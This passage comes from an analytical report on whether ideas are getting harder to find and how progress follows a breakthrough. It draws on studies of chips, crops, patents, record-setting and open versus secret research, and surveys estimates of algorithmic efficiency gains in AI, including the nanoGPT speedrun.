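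Chips clearly belong to the last group. Density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while effort rose 18-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher each year rose more than 160,000-fold. Whether chip ideas became harder to find therefore depends mostly on what "harder to find" means. The forecast for density is the same either way, because it depends on β and on how fast effort grows.

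For corn, the disagreement is about facts as well as words. Clancy's round figures imply a β of about 1, while the estimates in the table above run from 4.5 to 7.2. The gap comes largely from how research effort is measured. Total spending on agricultural research was flat for much of the period, but spending on corn seed research rose steeply as private companies entered the field. If seed companies replaced work that public breeders, equipment makers or farmers used to do, measuring only seed research exaggerates how much harder progress became.

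Nintil tried several sets of companies and two ways of adjusting for inflation on the same evidence, and found no plausible choice that gave constant research productivity in chips. But it concludes instead that if no industry has ever had constant research productivity, the models that assume it may be wrong. Scott Alexander similarly thinks people should expect steady progress from exponentially growing inputs by default. This fits the steady-trend view of a breakthrough well, provided the inputs keep growing.

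The same analysis raises the question of why the difficulty of research should always grow faster than researchers' tools improve, and nobody has answered it convincingly. Each new project is harder than the last, as a modern particle collider is harder to build than Marie Curie's laboratory was, but researchers also have much better tools than the Curies had. The estimates of β measure the balance between difficulty and tools but don't explain it.

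### Harder to find or harder to use

Even when research produces good ideas, the economy may not grow faster. The World Economic Forum's *We're not running out of good ideas* (2017) argued that disappointing growth in output per person is weak evidence of a shortage of ideas, since the problem could be how well companies use them. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

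Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tested this with 45 years of patent records covering all US companies. They split the path from research to growth into two steps, from research spending to patents and from patents to growth in a company's output per worker.

They found no general decline in the first step, from research to patents. Companies get more patents per unit of research than they used to, and a given percentage increase in research brings at least as large an increase in patents as before. The 2025 version of the paper also found little evidence of a decline across all companies in high-quality patenting. The link between patents and growth has been fairly steady. The decline appears in the part of company growth that patents do not explain.

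For example, suppose a company's output per worker used to grow by 3 percent a year, with patents contributing 1 percentage point and everything else 2. If the contribution from everything else falls to half a point, growth drops to 1.5 percent. Dividing growth by unchanged research spending would then make the company's researchers look half as productive, although they contribute as much as before.

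The weak point in this reply is that it uses patents to count ideas. A company's lawyers and managers decide how many patents to file, and they can split one invention into several. The steady link between patents and growth partly eases this concern, because a flood of trivial patents should have weakened the link. But it could also have held steady if companies' most valuable ideas had become both rarer and more profitable.

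The result mainly undermines inferences from company sales and national income, where many things besides research affect growth. It has little bearing on transistor density or corn yields, which measure the technology directly. The finding that it took 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not depend on a theory of company growth.

EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from a US think tank, points out that if falling research productivity is the main constraint on growth, a large supply of AI researchers is what the economy needs. If Fort and colleagues are right, the same supply could produce many more ideas without much more growth. AI software could then improve as quickly as chips did while the gains to the wider economy stayed modest.

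### Which industry AI software resembles

AI software has more in common with chips than with crops or drugs. Its efficiency improves by whole multiples, while crop yields improve by one or two percent a year. It is useful in many industries, so companies have a reason to keep expanding research even as each researcher achieves less. An AI researcher can also test many changes in a day, while a plant breeder must wait for a growing season and a drug company must run patient trials for years and then get regulatory approval.

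The forecast depends largely on which technology AI is compared with. Suppose a technology is doubling once a year today and λ is 1. The table shows how many doublings the law of idea production predicts over the next ten years for three values of β, with constant effort and with effort that doubles every year.

| β | Closest case | Doublings in ten years, constant effort | Doublings in ten years, effort doubles yearly |
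|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Chip density | 6.3 | 38 |
| 1 | Corn, on Clancy's figures | 3.0 | 10 |
| 4.5 | Corn, broad measure of effort | 1.1 | 2.7 |

All three rows start from the same rate of progress. With the β of chips, progress slows only gradually if effort stays constant and speeds up greatly if effort grows. With the higher β for corn, progress nearly stops under constant effort, and even raising effort a thousandfold over the decade yields fewer than three doublings. Under constant effort, the first year already differs, with 0.94 doublings at the β of chips and 0.45 at the higher β for corn. Direct estimates of r for AI software are uncertain and mostly lower than the figure for chips.

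Part of the gap between industries comes from the units used to measure progress. Suppose a computer's usefulness to its owner grew by only 3.5 percent a year while transistor density grew by 35 percent. Measured by usefulness, the same research effort would give a β of about 1.9 and an r of about 0.5, which would make chips look much more like crops. Algorithmic efficiency in AI is a similar kind of measure to transistor density, so a forecast of how much more valuable AI systems become to their users needs a separate estimate, probably with a higher β.

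Chips are also a poor guide to what happens when effort grows quickly. The effective number of chip researchers doubled about every ten years, while staff at the leading AI companies have at least doubled every year. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews of earlier estimates. One found that returns to research diminish only weakly as the stock of ideas grows, and the other that they diminish fairly strongly when more people work at once. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplicated work when an industry doubles its research within a year than when it expands slowly. If so, AI companies have been getting less from each doubling of staff than the chip record suggests, even if improvements in AI are just as easy to find.

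## How quickly follow-on improvements arrive, and how long they last

The data for chips, crops and drugs cover decades, so they are little help in studying the first months and years after a breakthrough. Some researchers have studied that period by logging every attempt at a task and noting which set a record. Others have tracked the best product on the market from year to year. The two methods seem to give opposite answers about how much of the progress comes after the breakthrough.

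### Records in nine domains

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, collected 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains. The domains include superconducting materials, protein structures, AI benchmarks, data-science contests, Formula 1 racing and laboratory experiments in which volunteers took turns improving a wheel. Every attempt has a score, and one that beats all earlier attempts at the same task is a record.

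Yin and Wang measured time in attempts rather than calendar time, so any burst in their data is a rise in the yield per attempt.

The same three patterns appeared in all nine domains studied. First, records tend to arrive close together, with long stalls in between. Second, the chance that the next record is w attempts away falls roughly in proportion to 1/w² or 1/w³. Waits ten times as long are therefore roughly 100 to 1,000 times rarer, but very long waits are still far more common than they would be if every attempt had the same chance of success. Third, most attempts fall within a few long stalls.

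Yin and Wang found that the number of records grows more slowly than the number of attempts, but faster than luck alone would explain. If every attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution, the hundredth would have a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth a 1 in 1,000 chance. The total would then grow with the logarithm of the number of attempts, to about 7.5 records after 1,000 attempts and 14.4 after a million. If each attempt instead had a fixed chance of beating the best, the number of records would grow in proportion to the number of attempts.

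A task with a recent record is also more likely to see another soon, and the longer a task has gone without one, the longer the next wait tends to be. As a result, the number of records per task diverges. If records were independent of each other, tasks that averaged 100 records would typically differ from that average by 10 or fewer. Yin and Wang found that the differences grew roughly in proportion to the average, so early leads and lags did not even out.

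The AI evidence is the thinnest of the larger datasets, with 10,439 algorithms on 385 benchmarks from the website Papers with Code, or about 27 attempts per benchmark. Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests, supplies 85 percent of all the attempts and about 2,800 per contest, so claims about very long runs of attempts rest mainly on the contests.

### Resets and refinements

Yin and Wang explain these patterns with a model that has two ways of making progress. A solution has many parts, each with a score between 0 and 1. A radical reset gives every part a new random score. An incremental refinement takes the best existing solution and replaces one part. The innovator tries new versions of that part until one beats the old version, then moves on to the next part.

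After someone has tried ten versions of a part, the next version has a 1 in 11 chance of being the best yet. Each failure lowers the odds. After a success, the search moves to a different part, where the odds are good again, so one record is often followed by another. Yin and Wang call this run of further gains a "runway". It ends, and a stall begins, when the search reaches a part that already has an unusually good version.

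In the model, the chance that the next record takes at least w more attempts is approximately

n/(n + w) × Q/(Q + w)

where n is the number of attempts so far and Q is the number since the last record. The first factor describes resets and the second describes refinements. Suppose a field has made 1,000 attempts. If the last record came 10 attempts ago, there is about an even chance that the next will come within 10 more. If it came 100 attempts ago, an even chance takes about 85 more.

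The second factor is the version of Lindy's law that Alexander used to estimate when the next AI paradigm might arrive, but it counts attempts instead of years. This difference matters when effort is growing. According to the first factor, there is an even chance that the next record from a reset will take more attempts than the field has made so far. With constant effort, a ten-year-old field could easily wait another ten years. If the number of attempts doubles every year, next year's attempts will roughly equal all earlier ones combined, so the chance of such a record stays near one half every year. This growth keeps the interval between resets constant, as the steady-trend view requires.

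The model has an unlimited number of parts to refine, so improvements never run out. The number of records grows roughly as n/log n, where n is the number of attempts, so a million attempts would bring about 500 times as many records as 1,000. But the gain from each record can become very small. No part can score more than 1, so if the parts' contributions add up to a fixed total, performance has a ceiling and can plateau even while people keep setting records.

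The model has one adjustable number, the share of attempts that are resets. Its main predictions don't depend on this number as long as some attempts are refinements, which helps explain why such different domains look alike. For the same reason, we can infer almost nothing from the three patterns about how often a field needs a new breakthrough.

### One large gain or many small ones

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, looked at the size of gains instead of their number. They combined the catalogues of two electronic component distributors, DigiKey and Mouser, into 1.74 million product records and closely studied 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year they took the level that only the best 1 percent of products surpassed, and counted an improvement of more than 26 percent over the previous best as a substantial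 advance.

Most of these advances were brief, with 49 of 63 episodes lasting only one year. In 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3 percent of the total gain, on a scale where every doubling counts equally. With steady progress, it would have accounted for 33 percent.

The choice of windows accounts for much of this figure, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that breakthroughs are used up almost at once. Every window begins with an advance, and advances are rare. In a larger set of 204 capabilities, they occurred in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11 percent. If advances of equal size fell at random at that rate, 79 percent of the windows would contain no second advance, and the first year would supply about 89 percent of the gain. Rare, unconnected jumps would therefore look at least as concentrated as the real record.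 M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that nobody can infer a mechanism from their figures without comparisons of this kind.

M'Hamdi and Jeong found little sign that the size of a jump affects how much progress follows. Larger first gains went with a slightly smaller share of gains in the next two years, but the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. The probability of an advance fell slightly the longer a capability had gone without one, as in Yin and Wang's data, but this decline was also indistinguishable from chance once they allowed for slow changes in how often advances occurred.

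Advances were also hard to predict. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to forecast them from four measures of past progress. Adding twenty measures of the wider market, such as competition between manufacturers, made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 years. When the larger model put the chance of an advance at 20 to 30 percent, one occurred about 11 percent of the time.

The two studies can both be right because counting records and summing gains measure different things. Suppose a breakthrough improves a technology by two doublings, and nine refinements then add a twentieth of a doubling each. Nine of the ten records are refinements, but the breakthrough accounts for 82 percent of the gain. If all ten happen within a year, annual data will show a single advance. Manufacturers may also refine a component before they sell it, so the first product in a catalogue can already include improvements that would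 appear separately in a log of attempts.

AI software can look quite different from this example. In the nanoGPT speedrun, the Muon optimizer raised training speed by 26 percent, about M'Hamdi and Jeong's threshold for a substantial advance. That is a third of a doubling, while all 77 records together produced five doublings. Most of the progress came from many modest gains. But the speedrun began years after GPT-2 showed that the underlying technique worked, so it doesn't measure the size of the original breakthrough.

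Other technologies have improved in steps too. M'Hamdi and Jeong cite a 2005 study by Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis of 14 technologies from four markets. Performance rose in jumps, with little improvement between them, rather than along a single S-curve. A forecaster who fits an S-curve during one of the slow periods will probably mistake it for a lasting plateau.

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) introduced a forecasting model called Step And Wait, in which a technology's performance improves in steps separated by waits. Across 25 technologies in six markets, the model predicted performance better than several smooth curves, including the exponential behind Moore's law. Technologies that had already taken many steps tended to take smaller ones at shorter intervals, while those with long waits tended to keep taking large steps.

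Sood and colleagues also found that improvements were smaller and less frequent when more technologies competed in a market. One explanation they considered is that rivals divide a limited supply of money and researchers. If so, the AI field's concentration on the transformer may have helped it improve faster, even if that concentration also reduced the search for a replacement.

### Why some breakthroughs start slowly

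A breakthrough can take years to attract follow-on innovation. Pezzoni, Veugelers and Visentin measured this delay for 10,782 new technologies in European patents filed between 1985 and 2015, according to VoxEU, a website where economists summarize their research. They counted a technology as new when a patent combined two classification codes for the first time, and later patents with the same pair as follow-on inventions.

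For example, a 1985 patent for a mouse engineered to develop cancer was the first to combine gene isolation with the injection of material into animals. More than 200 later patents used the same combination, including one for a diabetic mouse.

Pezzoni and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the number of follow-on patents for each technology. On average, a technology took about six years to reach 10 percent of its eventual total, and that total averaged 67 patents. Some took 17 years to reach 10 percent, and some had totals of up to 1,000. The cancer mouse took eight years to reach 10 percent of its total of 267.

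Technologies that combined dissimilar or unfamiliar components, or drew heavily on science, started more slowly but led to more follow-on inventions than those that combined similar or familiar components. Pezzoni and colleagues suggest that inventors face fewer surprises with components they know, but that others have already used up much of what those components offer. Scientific knowledge takes longer to absorb but has more possible uses.

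Part of this trade-off may come from how the study measured the start, which is when a technology reaches 10 percent of its eventual follow-on patents. A technology that eventually produces 50 reaches that point with its fifth patent, while one that produces 500 needs 50. If both gain five patents a year at first, the smaller one seems to start ten times faster. The S-curve also has a built-in ceiling, so the study cannot test whether follow-on innovation always levels off. The sample includes only successful technologies, so it omits slow starters that never took off.

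Despite these limits, the results are a reason not to judge a breakthrough by its first few years. A technique can set off a quick burst of improvements because it is similar to what people already know and therefore easy to adopt.

### What happens when more people get access

Follow-on innovation also depends on who can use a breakthrough. Comparing open technologies with closed ones doesn't show how much access matters, because companies tend to protect their most valuable inventions. Economists have therefore looked for cases in which a court or regulator changed who could use a technology.

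In 1949 the US government sued the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly, for shutting rivals out of the market for telephone equipment. A 1956 settlement required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge, a total of 7,820, or 1.3 percent of all US patents then in force. More than half of them had their main use outside telecommunications, because Bell did basic research and had worked on military projects.

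*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared 4,533 of Bell's patents with 70,180 others from the same years and technical fields that had drawn the same number of citations before the lawsuit against Bell. It used later citations by other companies to measure follow-on innovation. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954, the year Bell offered to license its patents. Over the next five years, Bell's patents drew 17 percent more citations than the comparison group's trend implied. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6 percent among large, old companies.

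The settlement had no such effect on telecommunications equipment. Bell's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect other companies' telephones, so rivals had no customers and little use for the free patents.

Bell had already offered transistor licences in 1952, for an advance payment of $25,000 against future royalties, and had run a nine-day course for engineers from almost 40 companies. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, applied the same kind of comparison to 72 transistor patents and found that follow-on citations rose by about 135 percent. When the 1956 settlement cut the royalties to zero, citations did not rise further. Access to licences and help using them seem to have mattered more than the price.

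Nagler and colleagues had trouble finding patents comparable to those on the transistor, though other methods gave similar results. They also could not separate the effect of the licences from that of the course. Companies that attended the course increased their follow-on work more than others did, relative to their usual patenting, but most of the total increase came from inventors who had not attended.

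Galasso and Schankerman (2014), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, used the random assignment of judges at the US appeals court that hears patent cases. Some judges are more willing than others to strike a patent down, so whether a patent survives depends partly on luck. Patents that were struck down went on to receive 50 percent more citations on average. The increase came entirely from small firms building on the patents of large ones. It appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. Companies fight in court mainly over valuable patents, so the effect on an ordinary patent is probably smaller.

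Patents on human genes seem to have had little effect on follow-on innovation. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the gene sequences in US patent applications with later research and commercial investment. Genes that ended up with patents had looked more valuable beforehand, so a simple comparison with other genes would be misleading. They instead compared successful applications with unsuccessful ones, and also used differences in how readily individual examiners granted patents. They found no effect large enough to matter with either method.

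A different restriction on genes did slow research. Celera, a private company, sequenced some genes before the public Human Genome Project reached them and controlled the use of its data for up to two years. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams found that these genes drew less scientific research and led to fewer products. The likely reason for the difference is that scientists could read a patented sequence because patents are published, whereas Celera limited access to its data.

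### Published and secret methods in AI

AI companies mostly protect their newest methods by keeping them secret, so the Bell and court studies may understate what openness would do in AI. Inventors could already read Bell's patents before the settlement and lacked only the right to use them freely, but a researcher outside an AI company may not know that a method exists.

Yin and Wang found direct evidence on this kind of secrecy in 19 programming contests. In the earlier contests, everyone could see every entry at once, but the organizers later hid all entries for the first two days. Participants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see each other's work as in hidden phases of the same length. In the later contests, records also came faster once the hidden phase ended. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers few contests, and the later ones may have attracted different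 people.

In data-science contests that kept solutions private, the current record holder kept setting new records at a nearly constant rate. Everyone else's chance of setting a record fell roughly tenfold for every tenfold rise in attempts. Record holders may be more skilled, but the gap also fits the idea that a solution is much easier to improve when you can see it. Yin and Wang expect a similar gap between AI companies with the best models and developers who cannot see how those models work.

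Suppose five AI laboratories learn that a technique works, and improving it can yield ten doublings of efficiency. As in the earlier examples, each laboratory puts in one unit of effort a year and finds 20 percent of the doublings that remain. The table compares the results if they publish every improvement and don't duplicate each other's work with the results if each keeps its improvements secret.

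| Doublings available to each laboratory | All improvements published | All improvements secret |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Year 2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Year 3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Year 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

In the example, publication produces a large burst of progress and an early plateau. Secrecy produces slower progress that lasts longer, partly because the laboratories spend effort rediscovering each other's improvements. The total improvement available is the same in both cases. Evidence from real technologies doesn't show whether the total is also the same outside the example, since Nagler and colleagues could not tell whether open licensing led to additional inventions or only made inventions happen sooner.

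Most AI methods fall somewhere between these cases. Secrets leak when people change jobs. Gordon Moore traced the start of Silicon Valley partly to Bell's generous licensing and partly to staff who left Bell, including William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor. Publishing a method may help few people if only a handful of companies can afford to test it at full scale, much as Bell's free patents did little for rival telephone makers.

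Secrecy also makes the pace of progress harder to judge from outside. A company might refine a method in private for a year and then release one model with all the improvements. Outsiders would see a single jump and could mistake it for a breakthrough, even though most of it came from small gains. They also wouldn't know how many of the easy gains the company had already made.

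## Measured algorithmic progress in AI since 2012

AI companies keep many of their methods secret, but outsiders can see how well a model performs and can often estimate how much compute its developer used to train it. To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers fix a level of performance and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. Published estimates of the gain range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because the studies measure different things. Most of the estimates also average over several years, so a burst lasting a year or two might not show up.

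### How researchers estimate efficiency

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to rebuild old models and compare them with newer ones. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that by 2019 a model could match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network, with 44 times less compute than AlexNet needed, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

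Hernandez and Brown suspected that their estimate of a 44-fold gain in efficiency was too low, because it measures progress only from AlexNet onward. Reaching the same accuracy with much older methods might have taken an astronomical amount of compute. Efficiency may therefore improve fastest before anyone has demonstrated a capability, which is roughly what Byrnes expects of a new paradigm.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with a score for how well each one predicted standard collections of text. The prediction error, called the loss, depends on the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from, roughly as

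loss = a / N^p + b / D^q

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. D is the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other letters are fitted constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more, at a constant yearly rate. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply. If parameters and tokens each counted for twice as much every 17 months, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8.5 months.

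In the study's preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relied on this study for its figure of 2- to 6-fold a year. But the data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. After an update to the data, Epoch AI gives a much wider interval for the same study, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

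The method also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. If the developers with the best techniques also use the most compute, the effect of one may be mistaken for the effect of the other. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped that assumption. They estimated the separate effects of compute, release date and developer on scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. DeepSeek got about 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Even within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times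 as efficient as one at the 10th.

Progress shared by the whole field raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first year of that period and its last nine months, or about 3.5-fold a year. But Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the top models' performance to compute, which grew about 5,000-fold over the period.

### Gains that grow with scale

Both statistical studies assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training models. They first changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the model keeps track of word order. Most changes saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the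 separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the improvements overlap.

Even with generous allowances for what they didn't test, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at this scale. Extending Ho and colleagues' trend over about a decade gives a 22,000-fold gain.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. For both designs, the part of the loss that a better model can remove falls as a power of compute:

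removable loss = c × compute^(−k)

The transformer has a larger exponent k than the LSTM, so its lead grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these lines to much larger training runs. At 2017 compute levels, the transformer's lead is about 77-fold. At 2023 levels, it is 352-fold, even if the transformer's developer splits compute badly between model size and data.

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022, finding that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. The error made little difference in the small models that Kaplan's team tested, but it wasted more compute as models grew. By 2023 the correction was worth about as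 much as a 3.7-fold increase in compute.

Including a 2.6-fold gain from all the other changes, the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 10.4 of the 11.7 doublings in that total. At a small scale, a decade of new algorithms brings only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have brought in ten years.

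An old reference model can make a single breakthrough look like years of steady discovery, and it can hide a plateau for as long as compute keeps growing. Suppose developers had found no better algorithm after the transformer but had kept increasing compute about 4.1-fold a year, as they did for notable models. Efficiency would not have risen at all measured against the transformer, but it would still have risen by about 63 percent a year measured against the LSTM. That rate implies that the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows about 2.2-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

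Scale also makes breakthroughs hard to recognize. If a method is only slightly better in a small experiment, researchers may drop it before anyone runs the large experiment that would show its value.

The extrapolation is the weak point. The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the LSTM results have to be extrapolated across about five powers of ten to reach the scale of 2023. A small error in k would make a large difference over that range. Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that researchers found methods that work best at large scale because companies were spending more on compute. If compute had stayed flat, researchers might have looked for methods suited to small models, and the gains at a fixed scale could have been larger than the 20-fold gain above.

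### Catching up with an existing capability

The highest estimate concerns how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. For each level of a widely used index of test scores, MIRI listed the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least compute, and drew a line through them. Averaging the slopes with subjective weights gave a 60-fold gain a year between 2023 and 2025, while the median slope gave 16-fold. MIRI forecast a gain of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

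The main objection is that the method is fragile. Few models define each line, and some of the slopes are implausibly steep. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 244 million-fold (5^12). The developer of the first model to reach a given level may also have used extra compute to make up for weaker methods, which exaggerates the gain from the next model. Removing two suspected cases has a limited effect, lowering the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and leaving the median at 16.

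Other problems push the estimate upward. Newer models have had more training aimed at the tests in the index. Many also learned from the outputs of larger models, whose compute the count leaves out. The choice of models matters a lot as well. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold within about two years among the main developers, but almost 8,000-fold once they included small developers.

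The catch-up rate comes closer to measuring the value of a proof of concept, since later developers know that the goal is possible and can often learn from the first model to reach it. Even a perfect measurement of this rate would not show how fast the best models improve.

Prices also give an estimate of algorithmic progress. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the price of running a model to reach a given score on a test from April 2024 to late 2025. The price fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the part due to algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps prices near cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a fall of about 3-fold a year. This measures the efficiency of using a model, which can improve at a different rate from the efficiency of training one.

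On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, the price of models in the highest score band fell 31-fold a year, while the price of those in the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. A burst of progress after each new capability would produce this pattern, with steep price cuts at first and smaller ones later. But the high-scoring models may also have benefited more from distillation or stronger competition, and eighteen months of data are not enough to separate these causes.

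| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, experiments | Loss, extrapolated to the compute of 2023 | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score | 2022–2025 | 3.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | Test score, after removing hardware gains | 2024–2025 | 3-fold |
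| MIRI | Index score, cheapest model so far | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gave a personal best guess in an Epoch AI newsletter that algorithmic progress is about 10-fold a year for all training, including the later stages that the pretraining studies leave out. His 80 percent range is 2-fold to 50-fold, and current evidence does not rule out either end.

### Whether the rate jumps and then fades

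We can't tell a burst from a steady trend using the figures in the table, because each is an average over its whole period. We would need the yearly rate of progress before and after each breakthrough. Ho and colleagues also assumed a constant rate in their equation, so their main result could not have shown a burst.

AlexNet is the hardest case to test. Hernandez and Brown start their record with it, and Ho and colleagues include few models from before 2017, so neither study shows the trend before AlexNet for comparison.

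Ho and colleagues ran a rough test of whether the transformer sped up algorithmic progress. They let the rate of progress change once, at the start of a chosen year, and repeated this for each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. Progress did not slow after the 2018 cutoff, which counts against any boost from the transformer fading quickly. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but warned that they had too little data to detect a smaller one.

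The test could miss a two-year burst of progress. If the rate had doubled in 2017 and 2018 and then returned to normal, the average rate from 2017 to 2022 would have been only a third higher than normal. The halving time would have fallen from 8.4 months to 6.3, which is well inside the interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Ho and colleagues also estimated that the transformer improved efficiency about 7-fold, with an interval of 3 to 46. That equals almost two years of ordinary progress. If the gain had arrived in one year, on top of the usual improvement, efficiency would have grown about three times as fast as normal that year. But Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that the gain arrived gradually as developers used more compute. In that case, the transformer would have raised the measured rate of progress for years, without a sharp jump at the start.

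Ho and colleagues estimate that the 2022 correction produced a 2- to 4-fold gain for the largest models of the time, which Epoch AI equates with 8 to 16 months of progress. Their data stop a year after the correction, which is too early to show whether the gains faded.

Gundlach and colleagues describe algorithmic progress as punctuated, with rare changes of architecture between long stretches of refinement, whereas Ho and colleagues' chart shows a smooth exponential. These descriptions can both fit the same history, because Gundlach and colleagues count ideas, while Ho and colleagues measure the combined effect of those ideas on models that were growing all the time.

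### The nanoGPT speedrun up close

The speedrun avoids several of these problems because the training text, the target and the hardware are all fixed, and every record comes with its date and code. The contest is small, but it is one of the few places where outsiders can watch follow-on innovation step by step.

The record history in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), the contest's public code collection, shows large early gains. The first 20 improvements cut the time from 45 minutes to 2.9 in eight months. Speed doubled almost four times, and each improvement made training about 15 percent faster on average. The next 56 records took about fourteen months and cut the time from 3.0 minutes, under slightly stricter timing rules, to 1.43. That is about one doubling, with an average gain of about 1.3 percent per record.

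Progress on the NanoGPT speedrun looks like a burst that faded, but the slowdown was uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stood near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, after entrants had already applied a long list of known techniques. That period could reasonably have been called a plateau, but the time then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months and was 86 seconds by March 2026. Wang (2026) reported a further cut in June 2026, from 79.7 seconds to 77.3.

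The pattern has much to do with where the ideas came from. In a note on the contest, METR used an AI coding agent to help sort the 77 records by how original each idea was. Ideas that entrants took directly from existing papers or software made training 6.7 times faster. Substantially adapted ideas sped it up by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest by a further factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records, the one that introduced Muon, rested on an invented idea, compared with a third of the later records.

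The early burst therefore came mostly from applying existing research. Between GPT-2's release in 2019 and the start of the contest in 2024, researchers had published improvements that nobody had yet combined in this program. Once entrants had used them, they had to find new ideas, and progress slowed. A field without a similar backlog of unused improvements after a breakthrough might not see a burst this large.

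METR also rated how deep each idea was. Records that it considered shallow or moderate account for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speedup, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the deep ones. Muon, the only one it rated a breakthrough, alone contributed a factor of 1.26. Deep ideas kept appearing, but the later ones saved much less time than Muon had. Record 58 introduced a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates words to each other, and record 62 introduced a new way to feed pairs of neighbouring words into the model.

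Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, and METR rated none of the four as deep. The company Prime Intellect let agents work on part of the contest in 2026 and found them very good at tuning and combining methods but poor at coming up with new ones.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used the contest to estimate a yearly rate. He treated its total speedup as a stand-in for all progress on GPT-2's original design since 2019 and spread it over seven years, which gives 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size fixed. Over only the 22 months of the contest, the same speedup would be more than 6-fold a year. The lower figure is the better guide to the field because most of the ideas predate the contest, but it is also an average over many years.

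Almost all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations. Running the same operations faster contributed only about 1.1-fold, partly because the starting program was already highly optimized. The total gain since 2019 is less certain. The 700-fold figure at the start of this report is Whitfill's estimate of the reduction in training time on the same hardware, while Gundlach estimates that cost fell about 75-fold.

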